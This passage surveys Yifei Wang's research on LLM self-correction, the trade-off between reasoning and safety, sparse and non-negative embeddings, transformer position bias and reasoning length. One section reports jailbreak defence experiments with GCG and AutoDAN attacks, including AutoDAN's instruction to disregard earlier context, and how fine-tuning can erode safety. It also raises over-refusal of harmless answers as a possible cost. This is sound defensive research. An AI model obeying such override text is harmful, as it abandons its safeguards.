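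The gains were larger in categories where the model assessed its first answers more accurately. This is only a correlation, but a controlled test supports a causal link. When the researchers supplied correct assessments and then replaced a growing share of them with wrong ones, the final accuracy fell almost linearly. Repeating the process could help for up to three rounds with correct assessments, but when the model relied on its own, it began to get worse after about one.

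A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve its answers even when the assessments of them were accurate. A written assessment that ended in a plain verdict worked better than a number alone.

The second test was defence against jailbreaks, using 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GCG attacks add text found by an automated search, either for one request or for use on many. AutoDAN writes long, persuasive instructions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna:

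| Defence | GCG, single request | GCG, transferable | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Self-reminder, an added instruction to be safe | 94% | 59% | 88% |
| Self-correction, repeating the request | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Self-correction, asking only for a better answer | 1% | 0% | 29% |

Only the first version of self-correction repeats the original request, and with it the attack, before the model's second attempt. AutoDAN's text includes an instruction to disregard what came before, which covers the model's own review. The second version only prompts the model to improve its answer in light of the review, but more than a quarter of AutoDAN's attacks still succeeded. Llama 2 was harder to attack in the first place, and a simple reminder also cut every attack's success rate to zero, so its results show little about the value of self-correction.

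The models judged harmful answers correctly almost every time, which probably explains why the method worked so much better here than on bias. But the review question was leading, because it suggested that the model should have withheld its answer. Attack success rates don't measure how often such a question would make a model withdraw a harmless answer.

Yifei Wang and colleagues acknowledged earlier evidence that self-correction without outside feedback fails to improve reasoning and planning. In their theory, this happens because a model that cannot tell a good proof from a bad one has no reliable scores to learn from.

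Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have ample room to review themselves. Yet a later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that they are not generally safer than the models they are built on. One study it covers found that they have enough knowledge about safety but fail to activate it while reasoning. If so, a model's ability to judge an answer helps only when something prompts the model to use it, as the explicit review question does in Checking-as-Context.

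*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It compared 32 models on five sets of safety tests and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. It attributes their safety to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. But these models also differ from the rest in their safety training, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of self-reflection.

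### Whether better reasoning makes models less safe

Yifei Wang had helped to raise this question the year before. *Are Smarter LLMs Safer?* (Ang Li, Mo and colleagues, February 2025) examined two common ways of improving a language model's reasoning, prompting and fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. It reported that better reasoning can make a model less safe. Yichuan Mo, one of the co-authors, describes the preprint as the first to reveal this trade-off.

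Zhao, Sui and colleagues later reported similar losses in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, which compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. Those trained for long reasoning had become less helpful and less harmless. This matters for self-correction because training that makes a model better at checking a calculation may also make it less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

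An ICLR 2026 paper, *When Thinking Backfires*, looked for the cause inside the models. It found that some reasoning patterns made models less safe, whether the patterns came from a prompt or training. After fine-tuning, reasoning and safety were more entangled in neurons important for safety than in other neurons. The greater the entanglement, the more the models tended to forget what they had learned before. This suggests that learning to reason can overwrite safe behaviour that depends on the same neurons.

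This loss of safety may be avoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that it often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off. In their tests, 16% of a fine-tuned model's responses to adversarial prompts were unsafe, and they lowered that share by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. Better settings can therefore probably prevent some of the harm from fine-tuning, but they would not help when a prompt alone leads a model to reason its way to an unsafe answer.

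## Sparse representations and how language models work

At MIT, Yifei Wang also worked on sparse embeddings for fast search, which grew out of research on contrastive learning. Wang also studied why language models give extra weight to the start of a text and why they sometimes do worse when they reason at greater length.

### Giving each dimension one meaning

The individual numbers in an ordinary embedding are hard to interpret. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (ICLR 2024), Yifei Wang, Qi Zhang and colleagues showed that the CIFAR-10 images that score highest on a single dimension may include both deer and aeroplanes. Yifei Wang and Zhang contributed equally to the paper, which appeared soon after Yifei Wang moved to MIT.

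They traced the problem to a symmetry. InfoNCE and similar losses depend only on the products of pairs of embeddings, and these stay the same if a rotation *R* turns all the embeddings together:

$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x'))=f(x)^\top f(x')$$

Nothing in the training therefore ties a concept to one particular dimension.

The fix is to add a step at the end of the network that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the network can no longer output the second because it contains a negative number. The network can still swap the two dimensions, but it can't mix them.

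The rule against negative numbers also makes embeddings sparse. If negative numbers are allowed, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero because the two products cancel. Without negative numbers, two images have zero similarity only if no dimension is active in both. Training pushes unrelated images towards zero similarity, so each image ends up using few dimensions. In the experiments, about 90% of the numbers in each embedding were zero.

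The paper also describes the ideal result. Suppose that every image belongs to one or more hidden classes and that the embedding has one dimension for each. For a close relative of InfoNCE, the best value for class *c* is then

$$\phi_c(x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

so each dimension measures how likely the image is to belong to one class. This solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the dimensions, if each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone.

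The proof relies on conditional independence, an assumption Yifei Wang and co-authors had criticised in 2022. They now defended it by arguing that the hidden classes, such as one type of car, can be much narrower than the labels. Narrower classes do make the assumption more plausible, but they also weaken the theorem's guarantee that a dimension will match a category people care about.

Accuracy rose slightly, for example from 58.6% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100. The researchers could also shorten the embeddings without lowering their image-search score, which stayed at 14.2 when they kept only the 512 most active of 2,048 dimensions. The same cut lowered the score of ordinary embeddings from 10.9 to 10.2.

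### Whether clearer features are more robust

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether interpretable features might help when data are poor. Many researchers believed that such features reduced accuracy. Zhang and Yifei Wang again contributed equally, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

They compared ordinary contrastive embeddings with two kinds whose dimensions are easier to interpret. One was the non-negative kind. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an existing embedding using only a few active numbers and learns by reconstructing the original. They then trained a simple classifier on each, after changing some of the training labels at random. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

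| Wrong training labels | Ordinary | Non-negative | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

A small mathematical example suggests why. A model must describe two concepts with one number, which can represent either the first concept alone or the first minus the second. When the labels are right, the mixed number separates the classes better because it contains information about both concepts. But wrong labels harm it more, and when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the single concept works better.

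The clearer features were also more robust when the researchers added noise to the images. But the main experiments used random noise and natural changes in the data, so they are not evidence of resistance to adversarial examples.

The paper includes a small test on language models, where fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and with a sparse version of LoRA. On sentences labelled by sentiment, ordinary LoRA raised an automatic score for harmful output from 4.83 to 7.90, while the sparse version lowered it to 3.53. On general instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.12 for ordinary LoRA and 6.04 for the sparse version. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

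### Compressing embeddings for search

A search system may store an embedding for each of millions of documents and compare every query with all of them. Shorter embeddings take less storage and are faster to compare. The usual way to get them is Matryoshka representation learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, which trains a model so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of an embedding also work on their own and the user can cut off the rest. The method requires training the whole model, and very short embeddings lose a lot of accuracy.

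Wen, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, proposed Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which keeps a few numbers from anywhere in a long embedding. Tiansheng Wen and Yifei Wang contributed equally to the paper, published at ICML 2025. The method works as follows:

1. An existing model, whose weights stay frozen, turns the input into an ordinary embedding *v* of, say, 2,048 numbers.
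2. A one-layer encoder expands it, by default to four times as many numbers.
3. The encoder keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest, and any negative ones, to zero. The result is the sparse embedding *z*.
4. A decoder tries to rebuild *v* from *z*. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version.
5. A contrastive loss pushes apart the sparse embeddings of different inputs. Because *z* has no negative numbers, this is a form of non-negative contrastive learning.

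The training objective combines these parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|v-\hat v_k\|^2+\tfrac18\|v-\hat v_{4k}\|^2+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{ncl}}$$

Here *v̂*ₖ is the version rebuilt from *k* numbers. The second term uses a version rebuilt from 4*k* numbers, which helps one encoder work at several levels of sparsity. The third term is meant to revive unused dimensions, and the last is the contrastive loss.

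A sparse embedding can hold more information than a truncated one because the positions of the active numbers also carry meaning. Two active numbers out of 8,192 can occupy about 33.6 million different pairs of positions, before counting their values. A Matryoshka embedding cut to two numbers always uses the same two positions.

On ImageNet, Wen and colleagues labelled each test image with the class of its nearest neighbour in the training set. With eight active numbers, CSR was right 67.8% of the time and Matryoshka 62.2%, compared with 71.2% for the full embedding. With 32, the two methods were closer, at 70.2% for CSR and 69.5% for Matryoshka.

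CSR also did well on text, but the comparison was less even because CSR started from a strong embedding model, NV-Embed-V2, while the Matryoshka results came from other models. Its scores dropped more in search than in classification. With 32 active numbers instead of 4,096, accuracy at classifying banking questions fell from 92.2% to 91.0%, while the score for finding evidence about scientific claims fell from 77.9 to 71.2.

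### Two or four active numbers

CSR worked poorly with only two or four active dimensions. One reason is dead neurons, which are dimensions that never become active for any input. Only the *k* dimensions that the encoder selects receive a training signal, so a dimension that stops being selected early in training gets no chance to improve. More dimensions die when *k* is smaller.

Lixuan Guo and colleagues addressed this in CSRv2, a paper to which Guo, Yifei Wang and Wen contributed equally. They start training with 64 active numbers so that many dimensions can become useful, then lower *k* steadily to its target over the first 70% of training and hold it there. They also use labels to choose better positive pairs, such as a question and a document that answers it, and fine-tune the whole embedding model.

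Together these changes cut the share of dead neurons from about 80% to 20%, according to the paper's summary. Its detailed results put the starting share at 90% for *k* = 2 and 70% for *k* = 4. The average score at *k* = 2 rose by 14 points over six kinds of text task, and the researchers measured how much each change contributed:

| Embedding | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka, two numbers | 33.8 |
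| CSR, *k* = 2 | 44.2 |
| CSR with gradual lowering of *k* | 45.3 |
| CSR with labels | 49.1 |
| CSR with both | 53.3 |
| CSR with both and fine-tuning (CSRv2) | 58.3 |
| Full embedding, 4,096 numbers | 70.0 |

Gradual lowering adds little by itself, but it adds about four points when the training uses labels. Training the whole model adds the last five points, though this gives up one of CSR's original advantages over Matryoshka. CSRv2 does far better than the other methods at this size but is still almost 12 points below the full embedding, so it suits a rough first search better than one where small differences in accuracy matter.

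The extreme sparsity also seems to make the dimensions easier to interpret. On film reviews, some dimensions of an embedding with 64 active numbers responded mainly to neutral words such as "I" or "today". With two active numbers, each dimension the researchers examined responded consistently to either praise or criticism. But with only one, dead neurons remained a severe problem.

### How much space and time this saves

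Sparse embeddings can cut storage by a factor of about a thousand. A full embedding of 4,096 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 16,384 bytes, so a million documents need about 16.4 gigabytes. A sparse embedding that stores only two values and their positions, also at four bytes each, takes 16 bytes, so a million documents need 16 megabytes.

Guo and colleagues report savings of up to 300 times in compute and memory, a figure based on search time. With a million documents, a query took 68.5 milliseconds with full-length embeddings and 0.227 milliseconds with embeddings that had two active numbers.

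This is less than the arithmetic suggests because much of the remaining time is spent on steps other than multiplication, such as starting the calculation, matching positions and handling the results. Matryoshka's timings suggest that some of this time is fixed, since cutting its embeddings from 16 numbers to two lowered search time only from 1.75 to 1.40 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues likewise found that sparse search with two active numbers needed about 4,000 times fewer multiplications than dense search with two, but it was only about six times faster in the later timings.

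Sparse storage also has overhead, because sparse formats usually record where each document's entries begin and software may use 64-bit indices. If the start positions and indices are both 64-bit, each document takes 32 bytes instead of 16, which halves the saving to a factor of about 500.

Indices also matter when the CSRv2 paper compares methods using the same amount of memory. It counts 64 active numbers, stored as one bit each, as 64 bits, which leaves out their positions. Identifying one position among 16,384 takes 14 bits, so a plain list of all 64 positions would need 896 bits. The comparison therefore favours the sparse embeddings.

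None of this reduces the work of computing the embeddings. Embedding a million documents took about 44 hours with either CSRv2 or Matryoshka.

### Why transformers favour the start of a text

Language models often find information at the beginning or end of a long prompt more reliably than information in the middle. They may also give the first token a lot of attention even when it means little. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (ICML 2025), Xinyi Wu, Yifei Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture.

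The main cause they identify is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its information from each. In the second layer it again draws equally on all three, but the second and third tokens' representations now contain information from the first. The first token's share therefore rises to 61%, and to 79% after a third layer.

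Wu and colleagues proved that even when attention is unequal, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. The softmax function is essential to this result because it never reduces a token's attention to exactly zero, so later tokens always keep some connection to the first. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the effect but doesn't remove it, since information from the first token can still reach later ones through several windows.

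Position encodings, which tell a model where tokens are, can pull the other way. One kind, the decay mask, lowers attention exponentially with distance, at a rate *m*. After *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes information can take between the two tokens, and the second penalises distance. Influence peaks at about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1) places back. With *m* = 0.5, the peak is about 15 places back for ten layers and 31 for twenty, so extra layers shift influence towards earlier text. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common method in language models, has a similar but much weaker effect.

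To test this, the researchers trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled items. The network had to find the item that matched a query and give its label. In the first experiment, the right answer was equally likely to be at any position during training. Deeper networks still favoured earlier positions under every encoding. The decay mask and RoPE both reduced this bias, the decay mask more than RoPE.

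In the second experiment, the right answer in training was always first or last. With the causal mask alone, a two-layer network learned to favour only the first position. With position encodings, it learned to favour both ends and did worst when the answer was in the middle, as large language models often do. This dip did not appear with the other training patterns tested, which suggests that both the data and the architecture contribute to it.

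The theory and the experiments both deal with networks made only of attention. Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation from layer to layer and should slow the drift towards the first token. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the bias in a large language model comes from the mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) later adopted the causal-mask explanation, which is more a sign of influence than independent confirmation.

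### When longer reasoning hurts

*When More is Less* mainly argues that accuracy in chain-of-thought reasoning rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. Yuyang Wu led the paper, and Yifei Wang was second author. It appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later at ICLR 2026.

The explanation is that adding steps makes each one easier but also allows more errors to build up, so there can be too few steps or too many.

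An invented example shows how this works. A problem takes 12 operations, split equally among the steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. Every step has a 2% risk of a slip, plus a risk of 0.5% multiplied by the square of the number of operations in it:

| Steps | Operations per step | Risk per step | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 4 | 10% | 73% |
| 6 | 2 | 4% | 78% |
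| 12 | 1 | 2.5% | 74% |

If the problem takes 24 operations, the best number of steps rises from six to 12. If a stronger model has a quarter of the risk that comes from difficulty, the best number for the original problem falls to three. Reasoning should therefore be longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

The second prediction depends on which errors the stronger model avoids. If it also makes a quarter as many slips, the best number in this example goes back to six. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) raises the related objection that the explanation relies on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. But its own theory also predicts a best length, which is shorter for more capable models.

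Experiments broadly support both predictions. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that the best reasoning length for one Qwen model rose steadily from school arithmetic through five levels of harder mathematics. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, larger and better models converged to shorter reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a length at which accuracy peaked, across ten tasks and a range of models.

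Other evidence comes from comparing a model's attempts at the same question. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), choosing the attempt with the shortest reasoning raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests. This does not prove that the extra length caused the errors, because a model may write more after it has already made a mistake. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones, which fits either explanation.

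*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes a different pattern, in which a model solves a question only if its reasoning exceeds a certain length. It asked models to shorten their reasoning, so it may mostly have captured the rising part of the curve. The falling part is less predictable on very hard problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* found no clear best length for the hardest group of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, although longer reasoning could still lower accuracy.
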